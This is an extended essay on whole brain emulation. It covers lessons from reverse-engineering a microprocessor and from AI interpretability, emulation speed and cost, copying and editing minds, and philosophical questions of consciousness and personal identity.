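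This experiment worked because the researchers had specific explanations to choose between. Researchers studying a human emulation would need such explanations even more, because they couldn't try every combination of cells. Suppose a million copies of Leo each tried one five-second puzzle after another at normal speed, with a different neuron silenced each time. Testing all 86 billion neurons would take about five days, but testing every pair would take nearly 600 million years.

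### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. An engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram. In Brown's (2014) retelling, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, the biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one transistor from each, and see what noises they made.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran a real version of this test on the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and, in nearly identical form, in the Atari Video Computer System. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, identified its 3,510 switching transistors, and written a simulator that tracked every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used the simulated chip to run ten seconds each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space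 Invaders and Pitfall, with no one playing, and treated the games as three kinds of behaviour.

Jonas and Kording chose a chip because engineers know what a good explanation of one looks like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes its stored numbers or sends a signal elsewhere. It stores the numbers in small memories called registers, and a separate unit does the arithmetic. That unit contains adders, which are made of simple logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to know whether common neuroscience methods would lead to this explanation.

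The researchers first disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether the chip could still draw each game's first image. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two of the games, and for 186 it stopped only one. Those 186 perform basic operations that only one game happened to need as it started up, but someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that some of them were specialised for Donkey Kong.

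Their other analyses also found real patterns that were easy to misread.

| Analysis | What Jonas and Kording found | What engineers know about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is only one physical type |
| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors that seemed tuned to particular brightnesses | The five examples they display have no direct connection with brightness |
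| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that differed between regions, as in a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another | A correct link from the registers to the accumulator, where the chip keeps results, but no link back during Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns | Patterns that matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

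*Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes further experiments on the same chip. Disturbing transistor 452 affected most of the others because it is linked to the circuit that synchronizes the chip's parts. The effect also varied over time, possibly in part because of signals from the console's graphics chip. A transistor can therefore be vital to every game without doing any calculation specific to games, and the same experiment may give different results a moment later.

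This is strong evidence that understanding doesn't follow automatically from enough data. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram, a perfect recording and the ability to disable any part. The simulator was itself a very successful emulation of the chip. The wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor were enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour, but the standard analyses didn't explain it.

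The brain has more specialised regions than a chip, which might make lesions more informative, but it also adapts to damage, has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and is far larger, all of which could make these methods work worse. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that we should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they see little reason to think the methods would be more meaningful on brains.

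They suggest it would have helped to know that processors contain adders, because they could then have looked for one. They also suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instruction the chip was carrying out. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) similarly argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of what the chip's parts do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) instead stresses the need for a formal definition of what it means to understand a circuit.

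The experiment on Leo avoids some of the study's weaknesses because it compares two nearly identical puzzles, tests a specific guess about each group of cells, and checks the same cells in other tasks. But researchers can give a chip a single instruction, and they couldn't do that with Leo. Even a simple puzzle requires him to listen, remember, pay attention and speak. They would also have to guess what to look for. Psychologists could suggest candidates, such as a mental list of people in order of age, but the brain may solve the puzzle in a way nobody has thought of. Jonas and Kording warn that if the brain isn't simple, guessing models and testing them may never lead to the right one.

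### Artificial networks are open to inspection too

The artificial neural networks behind modern AI are intelligent systems that researchers can already record, rerun and alter as freely as they could an emulation. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, is probably the best available guide to what researchers could learn from an emulated brain.

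Researchers so far understand these networks only in part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what the systems can do and what we know about how they do it. Developers design the training process, but they don't choose what a network learns from it. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, compared the work to gardening. A gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it without knowing how the plant works.

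Researchers have nevertheless explained some abilities. In 2023 Wang and colleagues found a circuit that a language model uses to identify who receives something in a sentence. For example, if a sentence begins "After Lena and Omar met, Omar handed the keys to", the next word should be "Lena". The circuit consists of attention heads, components that move information between words. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points to many other interpretable mechanisms in large models, though researchers haven't agreed on a formal definition of a mechanistic description.

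These successes cover a small part of what the networks do. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), research was limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) still found that explanations typically covered only a narrow set of abilities, prompts or neurons. Some of the obstacles also arise in studying brains. When researchers disable attention heads, later parts of the network can partly compensate, by different amounts for different inputs. The effect of disabling a part may therefore understate how much the network normally relies on it.

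An emulated brain could be easier to study than an artificial network in some ways. Neuroscientists know something about what different brain regions and cell types do, and an emulated person could describe how she solved a puzzle, though people's accounts of their own thinking aren't always accurate. But a simulated neuron would be much more complicated than a unit in an artificial network. OpenAI's researchers made their networks easier to analyse by training them with few connections between neurons, but redesigning an emulated brain in this way would change the thing researchers wanted to explain.

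Developers train most artificial networks by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting the connections to reduce errors. Jonas and Kording suggested in 2017 that if the brain learns in a similar way, it may be hard to understand for the same reason these networks are. The comparison doesn't show that understanding is impossible, since researchers have already explained parts of large language models after only a few years of having them. But it does suggest that explaining a finished emulation could be a long scientific project. Kurzweil's plan depends on that project succeeding well enough to show people how to design something better.

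### What one human emulation could not show

Even a complete explanation of how Leo reasons would cover only one kind of intelligence. Some features of his brain may be necessary for any intelligent system, while others may be accidents of human evolution. Experiments on Leo alone couldn't show which features are necessary.

For example, people can keep only a few items in mind at once. This limit might be useful because it forces us to summarise, or it might exist only because extra neurons use too much energy. If researchers let Leo keep many more items in mind and he became confused, they would learn that the rest of his brain relies on the limit, but not that every intelligent system needs one.

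Removing layers of detail has the same weakness. If Leo can't reason without neuromodulators, they are necessary for a brain organised like his. An artificial network might perform the same function with a few stored numbers, or reason without anything similar.

More human emulations would help only a little. By comparing them, researchers could learn which features vary from person to person and which appear in everyone. But all human brains share the same evolutionary history, so a universal human feature could still be an accident of that history.

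Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same when a system is built in different ways. This is easier with artificial networks, because researchers can train many of them from different random starting points. In some cases, they have found that the overall method stays fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the parts that carry it out change. To run a comparable test on Leo, researchers would have to raise new emulations with altered brains from infancy, which would require a good model of how brains develop. Copies of the adult Leo would all start with the same organisation.

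Comparisons with AI would be more informative in some cases. One intelligent system that lacks a feature is enough to show that intelligence doesn't require it. A language model doesn't sleep, so sleep isn't necessary for anything a language model does, even if people reason badly without it. Shared features are weaker evidence of what intelligence requires, because language models learn from human writing and may have picked up human ways of reasoning that another intelligent system could do without.

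Researchers might learn more about intelligence in general from an emulated octopus than from a second emulated human, because octopuses evolved large brains separately. If people, octopuses and AI systems trained without human data all solved a problem the same way, researchers would have reason to suspect that the method was more than an accident of human evolution.

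## Would an emulated mind be better than a human one?

A perfect emulation of a person would have that person's weaknesses, and removing them would make the copy less faithful. An emulation of Ruth, an accountant, would be quick with figures and bad with names, as she is. Like her, it would keep only a few items in mind at once, know nothing about Portuguese law, and always underestimate how long its work would take. Schons's optimistic estimate for the first human emulation is tens of billions of dollars, which is far more than another accountant's work would be worth.

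This deflationary view is right that an emulation would be no better than the brain it copies, as long as the computer runs Ruth exactly as her brain did. But she is now software, which people can run at different speeds, copy, save and edit. Any advantage over the original has to come from one of these.

### How fast would an emulation run?

An emulation of Ruth running at a thousand times human speed would experience a year in about nine hours. If it ran at a hundredth of human speed, that year would take a century, and the original Ruth would be more useful to her employer.

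The answer depends mainly on how much biological detail the emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom made order-of-magnitude estimates of the storage and computing power needed to run a human brain in real time. The last column below applies their figures to a computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second.

| Level of detail | Storage (terabytes) | Operations a second for human speed | Time to simulate one year |
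|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 5 minutes |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 4 days |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10²² | 100 years |
| 6. Metabolome | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 100,000 years |
| 7. Proteome | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 1 million years |
| 10. Single molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 10²³ years |

Most participants in the 2007 poll thought an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Depending on the level, Ruth could be a hundred times faster than a human being or a hundred thousand times slower on the same computer. Going from level 4 to level 5 increases the storage needed by only a quarter but multiplies the computing power needed by 10,000, so Sandberg and Bostrom expected speed to be a harder problem than storage.

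Counting operations also overstates the computer's performance. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits for mammal-sized brains are now memory and the connections between chips. The Fudan University simulation was slow largely because its processors kept waiting for messages from one another.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, tries to take these limits into account. Its author made many of the estimates with help from the AI model Claude and calls them rough. The memo starts from a model in Zanichelli and colleagues' report. This model has ion channels and five compartments per neuron, and needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, some 700 times less than Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrophysiology. The difference shows how uncertain all such numbers are.

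About 98% of the emulation's computation goes to updating 170 trillion synapses 10,000 times a second. Neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of these updates change nothing. A program that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived might run the whole emulation 10 to 50 times faster. It would still need to keep several petabytes of data in fast memory, which would take 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100s, chips widely used for AI. Renting them would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

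The memo puts the top speed of such a machine at about five times human speed. The program advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of Ruth's time, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, a step can last 20 microseconds, and the neuron calculations take about 11 of those. At ten times, a step can last only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. Above a hundred times, there would be barely enough time for one message to cross the network and return. A computer that keeps memory and processing together, as neuromorphic chips do, might avoid this limit, but nobody has built one big enough. A thousandfold speed-up is therefore possible in principle, but we shouldn't expect it from a first emulation.

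### Faster thought and better thought

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so making a system faster doesn't by itself make it more intelligent. At a thousand times human speed, Ruth could do a month's work in ten minutes, and her clients might well think she was a genius. But running faster wouldn't help her have an idea that is beyond her.

In practice the line is less clear. With more time, Ruth could check her work, try a second approach or learn Portuguese law. She would do better on any test with a deadline, so someone who judges intelligence purely by behaviour has to decide whether a test of intelligence should have one. Some futurists call human-level thought at much greater speed "weak superintelligence". The name is reasonable if we remember that it describes how much Ruth gets done, and that extra time doesn't help with everything. For example, a chess player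 who doesn't understand why she keeps losing can repeat the same mistake for years.

Extra speed also helps less when the work has to wait for something else. Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. An emulated neuroscientist running a thousand times faster than a human brain would wait between 80 and 250 years for them by her own clock, unless somebody paused her. If a human colleague took five seconds to answer her question, she would wait 83 minutes.

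She would also live through forty years of experience in about two weeks. Nobody knows what centuries of experience would do to a human memory or personality, and a faithful copy of a brain that evolved to last several decades might not cope well.

### Copies and backups

Copying is a clearer advantage than speed. If a surgeon trains for fifteen years, a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait for someone else to train. A hospital with an emulated surgeon could make a copy as soon as it had another computer. Sandberg and Bostrom write that the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense.

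In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy of emulated workers. Employers copy the minds of a few unusually productive people vast numbers of times, and many of the copies run much faster than humans. The copies don't have to be cleverer than the originals. A company could put ten thousand copies of a very good engineer on one project, and the economy could grow as fast as people could build computers to run more workers. Competition among the copies would push their wages down towards the cost of running them.

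Hanson's argument that ordinary minds could transform an economy by their number and speed is sound, but it depends on computing that is far cheaper than today's. If it costs $40,000 an hour to run Ruth, nobody will hire her to do accounts. The memo's central figure is 20,000 H100s per emulation, and it cites a forecast that the world would have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If those chips did nothing else, they could run about 2,000 emulated people.

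Copies of one person are also less useful than the same number of different people when the task calls for judgement. Suppose eleven people each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If they vote, the majority will be wrong only about 8% of the time. Eleven fresh copies of Ruth would tend to make the same mistakes together, so voting would help much less. Copies could study different subjects, but there is no obvious way to merge what they learn into one brain, because each copy's synapses would have changed differently.

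Backups would let Ruth survive accidents that would kill an ordinary person. Storing one backup would cost about $200,000 a month, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10,000 terabytes and a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte each month. Her employer could also save a copy of her on a morning when she had slept well and start every working day from that copy. She would always start work rested, but with no memory of the previous day's work. This might suit someone who answers unrelated questions, but it would be useless for a long project.

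### Could people edit an emulation to make it cleverer?

Editing is the one change that could take an emulation beyond human ability. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an emulated person could raise her own intelligence by modifying herself. But Safron's doubt applies here too. Ruth would have access to every synapse, yet she might not know which to change, because she would understand her own neurons no better than neuroscientists do.

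Backups would at least make trial and error possible. Researchers could save Ruth, change something, test her, and restore the saved version if she got worse. At $40,000 an hour and normal speed, testing one change for a week would cost about $6.7 million. A week may be too short, because some changes would affect how she learns, and the damage might take months to appear. If Ruth can suffer, these experiments would also raise moral questions.

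Small changes to a brain can have wide effects. The memo points out that a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think, and that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form memories. Even an apparently simple improvement, such as removing Ruth's need for sleep, might also stop her from consolidating her memories.

For a long time, the easiest way to get a cleverer emulation would probably be to scan a cleverer person. That would make the best human abilities much more widely available, but it wouldn't improve on them.

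### Would emulation lead to greater intelligence?

Chalmers's argument that an emulated brain would be an AI is only the start of a longer one. He calls a system AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. His "extension premise" is that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades, unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. He supports it as follows:

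1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Chalmers points out that having children is already a method of creating human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Emulation has the same problem, because once an emulation captures everything that matters in a brain, making it more accurate only makes it a closer match to the same person.

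Chalmers therefore adds that a non-extendible method might help people find an extendible one. Emulated researchers working quickly or in large groups could speed up the search. People might learn to modify emulations, or learn enough from them about thinking to design something better. This is plausible, but it makes emulation weak support for the premise, because each route needs something that a first emulation wouldn't provide, such as cheap computing or a good theory of how the brain works. Chalmers accepts that emulation "will not on its own suffice for AI+".

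Machine learning offers much better support. Chalmers expected that if people produced AI this way, they would soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Today's AI developers routinely do both.

### Mandelbaum's critique and Hanson's reply

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum questions whether emulation is a good route to superintelligence or immortality, the two goals people usually have for it. He thinks its great attraction was that people could copy a brain without understanding it. But he argues that a connectome isn't enough. The mind may depend on functional details below the level of the neuron, in which case builders will need far more data and computing power than enthusiasts assumed. Or consciousness may depend on the brain's biology itself, so that a digital copy wouldn't be conscious.

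Mandelbaum takes the second possibility seriously partly because of an argument by Block. In a classic experiment, people briefly see three rows of four letters. If a signal then tells them which row to report, they can name three or four letters from it, whichever row it is. Without the signal, they can name only three or four of the twelve. Block concludes that they consciously see all the letters but can access only a few, so being conscious of something can't simply mean being able to report it or reason about it. Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is still a serious contender, not that this argument proves it.

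The experiment seems to be weak evidence against emulation. At most, it counts against theories that identify consciousness with access. An emulation would copy the activity in the visual system that briefly holds all twelve letters, as well as the processes that let a viewer report four of them. Block's argument gives no reason to think this activity has to occur in living cells.

If the biological theory is true, though, Mandelbaum thinks uploads might have no desires, which could make them "giant calculators" that we could neither control nor understand. Emulation would then lose its main attraction, because we would have to learn how the machinery worked. On immortality, he doubts that a copy of your connectome would be you if it was "a sickly sloth" while you were full of energy and ideas.

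In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Hanson replies that everyone who discusses emulation already knows two of Mandelbaum's main claims: more detail means more work, and an upload can't make anyone immortal if it isn't conscious. Hanson rejects only the claim that an unconscious emulation would be useless, arguing that it could still do the person's job.

Hanson is right about work, provided that the emulation behaves like the original. But his reply wouldn't reassure a woman who is considering a brain scan as a way to live longer. She wants to know whether she will experience anything afterwards, and Hanson concedes that nobody has the data to tell her. He shows that many human-level workers would be valuable even if nobody knew what, if anything, they felt, but he doesn't show that an emulation would be more intelligent than a person.

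### Emulation and AI in 2026

People once hoped that emulation would be the first route to human-level AI. Mandelbaum reports that Sandberg estimated even odds of a human emulation by 2064. Even Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s, long after Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI). Any emulated person will therefore very likely wake up in a world that already has machines at least as capable as she is.

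The memo also finds emulation very expensive. Running Ruth would cost $40,000 an hour, and she would think at one to five times human speed, so an hour of her thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times as much as an hour of a well-paid professional's time. The same chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. One copy could write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while Ruth would need several hours.

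These prices will have changed by the time anyone can build an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the amount of memory a dollar buys grows tenfold every 4.8 years. If that held, a 200-fold gap between the cost of an emulation and human wages would close in about 11 years. But the same chips would make AI cheaper too. AI developers can also leave out whatever a task doesn't need, while a faithful emulation has to include the parts of the brain that control balance and digestion.

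Engineers might reduce the computation an emulation needs by training a smaller network to imitate it. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimates that about 10¹⁵ operations a second could be enough to match the brain's abilities, hundreds of times fewer than the memo's emulation would use. The memo's author thinks such a network could probably learn to reproduce the next few seconds of Ruth's behaviour, but is much less confident that it could capture how her beliefs change over years. If it couldn't, it would be closer to a simulation of Ruth than an emulation.

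Advanced AI could speed up the work of emulation, though perhaps not by enough for emulations to affect the transition to AGI. Even with AGI to plan the experiments and process the images, the memo estimates that researchers would need:

- 3 to 12 months to work out how each type of neuron responds and changes, since cultured neurons take so long to mature
- 2 to 4 months to scan, emulate and test at least one mouse brain
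- 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain

Most of this has to happen in order. The memo estimates it would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. The estimate assumes that nothing important about neurons remains to be discovered, so it could easily be too short.

People disagree about whether to speed up work on emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly help people build other kinds of AI sooner. The memo's author thinks this effect would be tiny. Most of the important ideas in modern AI owe little or nothing to neuroscience, and by the memo's rough calculation, spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. The memo is more persuasive about ordinary progress than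 about the chance that brain research will turn up one very important idea, which is hard to judge from an average like this.

Emulations could matter more if governments stopped AI development long enough for them to catch up. The memo guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that international politics would allow such a pause, which gives a 1% chance overall. People might then want emulations of individuals whose values they trusted. The memo doubts that this trust would be justified, because researchers can inspect and test an AI model far more thoroughly than a copied brain, and even a perfect copy of a decent person might not stay decent in such strange circumstances.

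## What new questions about minds would an emulation raise?

Suppose the emulated Ruth wakes up, says she feels fine and asks for her house keys. Her engineers could easily check her arithmetic against the original's, but it would be much harder to tell whether she really felt fine, or whether the keys were hers.

### How could anyone tell whether it was conscious?

We could simply ask Ruth whether she is conscious. According to *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued that a simulation equivalent to a brain would claim to be conscious, and asked why we should think it was deliberately lying. But Ruth could say something false without lying. If Searle is right, the program would produce the words "I feel fine" with nobody in the computer to deceive us.

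As Prinz pointed out, she would say this either way. Evidence changes the odds that she is conscious by the ratio

P(she reports experience, if she is conscious) ÷ P(she reports experience, if she is not)

For a faithful emulation of a woman who talks about her experiences, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains, made a similar point about survival. The respondent said that if someone was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation, the emulation would be enthusiastic too, "by definition of faithful emulation".

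A chatbot trained on human writing can also describe the taste of coffee. It learned from people who had tasted coffee, so their experience explains its words. It needn't work anything like a coffee drinker's brain. The emulated Ruth's words come from a copy of the processes that made the original Ruth talk about coffee as she did. If the emulated Ruth can answer questions about the taste that she has never been asked, the copy probably includes whatever in a human brain causes such talk.

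This makes her a much better candidate for consciousness than the chatbot, mainly because of how the engineers built her. Her words only confirm that they did it well. A functionalist who thinks that whatever causes our reports of experience also makes us conscious should believe her. Seth could agree that the engineers had copied all those causes and still say that experience needs a living body.

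The philosopher Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner designed a test for AI consciousness, described in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020). To stop the AI from borrowing its answers, the developers keep it off the internet and away from anything people have said about consciousness. They then ask it, for example, whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. It passes if it easily grasps ideas such as life after death or swapping bodies.

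An emulated adult couldn't take this test, because she would remember a lifetime of conversations about such things. Builders could in principle raise an emulated child who had never heard such conversations. But a faithful emulation would say whatever the real child would have said in the same isolation, so the original problem would remain.

In Daily Nous' *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, Schneider says that passing her test is sufficient but not necessary for consciousness, and recommends a toolkit of tests that includes integrated information theory. These tests would probably conflict for an emulation on a conventional computer, making the toolkit less useful, because the emulation would talk like a conscious person while integrated information theory would imply that the machine contained no conscious person.

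The neuroscientist Caitlin Lienkaemper doubts that we could trust any measurement yet. She says that no theory of consciousness is complete enough to justify such trust, and that predictions which hold for human brains might not hold for machines. She is one of six researchers interviewed in *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026) by the McGovern Institute, the MIT brain research centre where they work.

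### Schneider's chip test

Schneider's other proposal relies on a person's own account of her experience. Doctors temporarily suppress a small area of a volunteer's brain and let a silicon chip do its work. The volunteer then checks whether anything is missing, such as part of her visual field. If so, she tells the doctors, who stop. Otherwise they move on to the next area, until chips are doing the work of the whole brain. One failure might only mean the chip was badly made, but a long run of failures would suggest silicon was the problem.

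Ana could never report a change during her operation, because her chips did exactly what her neurons had done. Schneider expects real chips to differ from neurons at the finest scale, so a volunteer might notice a loss and report it.

Udell and Schwitzgebel object that the test has an "audience problem". Only people who wouldn't believe a fully uploaded woman who said she was as conscious as ever need the test, and they have no good reason to believe her when she is 90% silicon either. Udell and Schwitzgebel illustrate this with a deliberately crude model, in which one part of the brain introspects by sending queries to the others. Suppose a chip has replaced the area responsible for feeling thirsty. A good chip answers the query just as the neurons would have, so the volunteer concludes that she feels thirsty. If silicon can't support feelings, she is wrong, even though nobody designed the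 chip to fool her.

Given this objection, a pass would convince almost nobody who had doubts. A failure would be more useful. If volunteers kept reporting that colours had vanished, engineers would know that their chips lacked something the brain uses to judge its own experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel see a similar, more modest use for the test, as a check that a replacement keeps the brain's intermediate-level organisation. That would help people build a faithful emulation but wouldn't show whether it was conscious.

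### Would people simply come to believe?

Chalmers expects that having friends with partly artificial brains would convince most people that such friends have experience. He thinks doubting this would come to seem like doubting that people of another ethnicity or gender have experience. The prediction is plausible, but the comparison doesn't justify the belief, because people of every ethnicity have the same kind of brain, and the question about an upload is whether having a different kind matters.

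Many specialists already think emulations could be conscious. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise about computer systems that have experiences. The table gives their median answers.

| Type of system | Chance that some could have experiences in principle | Chance of being the first that does |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
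| Machine learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |

The median estimate of the chance that no such system will ever exist was 20%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who take the subject seriously. Philosophers as a whole seem less sure. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 39% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it, though the question didn't mention emulations.

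The experts' answers also suggest a problem for Chalmers's prediction. If machine learning systems come first, people will have argued about talking machines for decades before they meet an emulated person. Someone who has learned to ignore a chatbot's remarks about its feelings might ignore Ruth's too, even though they would have better reason to believe her.

### Would it be the same person?

Ruth could be conscious without being the woman who went in for the scan. *Replication Ethics* (2017) treats the claim that they are the same person as a separate assumption, since an emulation might not be related to the original in the way that you are related to yourself a second ago. Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. His principle that the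 same organisation gives the same experience therefore doesn't settle who an emulation is.

He then supposes that a harmless scan has produced a digital copy of a man called Dave. BioDave still has Dave's body, while DigiDave runs on a computer. Both remember being Dave, but most people would say that BioDave keeps the house and the friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. This leads to an argument against uploading:

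1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

Chalmers sets a second argument against it, in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits every month:

1. Replacing 1% of Dave's brain doesn't turn him into someone else.
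2. So the fully artificial man after 100 months is still Dave.
3. It shouldn't matter whether the process takes years, hours or seconds, or happens all at once.
4. So Dave survives when a computer replaces his whole brain in an instant.

The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument has a false premise. Which premise seems false depends on one's view of what makes someone the same person over time.

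| View | What Dave's survival requires | After a destructive scan | After a harmless scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same living brain or body | Dave is dead | BioDave is Dave |
| Psychological | Memories and other mental states that follow from Dave's in the right way | DigiDave is probably Dave, if he is conscious | Both have a claim |
| Closest continuer | A successor more closely related to Dave than any other | DigiDave is Dave | BioDave is Dave |
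| Fission | A relation to Dave that more than one successor can have | Dave survives as DigiDave | Dave survives as both, though he is identical to neither |

The closest-continuer view blocks the first argument, but it has a consequence that is hard to accept. Suppose the hospital expects the scan to destroy Dave's brain, but a nurse saves it. DigiDave would then not be Dave, because of what a nurse did in another room.

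The fission view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters to us is a kind of continuity that can branch, rather than strict identity. Chalmers considers it the best reply to the first argument. It fits the cases well, although it doesn't settle which Dave would own the house.

Chalmers thinks the best reply to the second argument is that the intermediate stages matter. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one at a time still have the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Someone could also say that Dave survives less and less as the months go by. Chalmers answers that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be slowly killing us too. He leans towards thinking that people survive uploading, and is reasonably confident about the gradual kind, but he would hesitate before having a destructive scan.

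The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe has proposed a method that falls between the two, described in *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?*, a post on an Oxford University ethics blog. Surgeons would separate the halves of a patient's brain and connect each to an empty artificial hemisphere, hoping that the patient's consciousness would spread into both. They would then detach the artificial hemispheres and join them. This would keep the patient's experience continuous, but it could leave three minds, one in each natural half and one in the joined artificial halves. The post compares this to an early embryo splitting into identical twins. It concludes that we should ask whether what matters to the patient would continue, and on some views it would.

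Most philosophers are more pessimistic than Chalmers about uploading. The 2020 PhilPapers survey included questions about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation and about a "teletransporter" that rebuilds a person from new matter.

| Case | Survival | Death | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital emulation | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

Only about 19% of respondents favoured a biological view of identity, compared with 44% for a psychological one, so the biological view can't account for all the pessimism about uploading. Some respondents probably doubted that an emulation would be conscious at all. The original body is gone after either uploading or teletransportation, but teletransportation produces a living brain.

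Companies already offer to preserve a customer's brain at low temperature after death, so people have to make decisions that depend on these questions. Chalmers compares reviving such a brain to waking someone from a long coma. Slicing it up for a scan would rule out revival, so a customer who thinks an upload is only a copy has reason to leave instructions to wait for revival. It may never be possible to revive or upload a preserved brain. When researchers asked neuroscientists how likely it was that a brain could be emulated from preserved tissue, the median answer was around 40%, according to Gizmodo, though answers varied widely.

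Several of the McGovern Institute researchers worry that people could mistake an emulation for the original person. Catherine Liang thinks a model of someone's memories and personality might serve as a "digital descendant", but says it would be catastrophic if the process only made a copy while the original person died. Jeffrey Brown II fears that people could give up their health or independence for a model that isn't really them. Asking the emulation wouldn't settle whether it was the same person, because BioDave and DigiDave would both sincerely say they were Dave.

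### How many minds would there be?

An engineer might run Ruth on two computers at once in case one failed. If both started in the same state and received the same inputs, they would go through the same steps. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether there would then be two streams of experience or one. He calls these answers Duplication and Unification, and defends Duplication.

One of Bostrom's arguments against Unification is ethical. If Ruth has a terrible headache and Unification is true, switching on the second computer adds no pain to the world, which is hard to believe. Bostrom also thinks the universe is probably infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nothing we do can add pain or pleasure to the world.

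Another argument for counting identical experiences separately is about evidence. In an infinite universe, some astronomers measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at 3.1 degrees above absolute zero, when it is really 2.7. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because far more astronomers get the right answer than the wrong one. If identical experiences counted only once, there would be about as many experiences of the wrong reading as of the right one, and we would lose this reason to trust ours.

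The simplest argument against Unification, and perhaps the best, is that if it were true, your brain might stop producing experience tonight merely because some brain in a distant galaxy had already been in the same state.

Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious program. Someone draws an imaginary line down the middle of every wire and component, slides a thin layer of insulation along the line, and moves the two halves apart. Drawing the line changes nothing, and the halves are already independent by the time they move apart. The second mind must therefore appear with the insulation, even if no current was crossing the line. The insulation matters because the two halves could now behave differently if their inputs differed. Bostrom's answer relies on what a machine would do in other circumstances, a dependence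 that Maudlin found puzzling.

It also has practical consequences. Two independent data centres would run two Ruths. A computer that duplicates each tiny operation and combines the results before the next would still run only one, because no single operation is complex enough to support experience.

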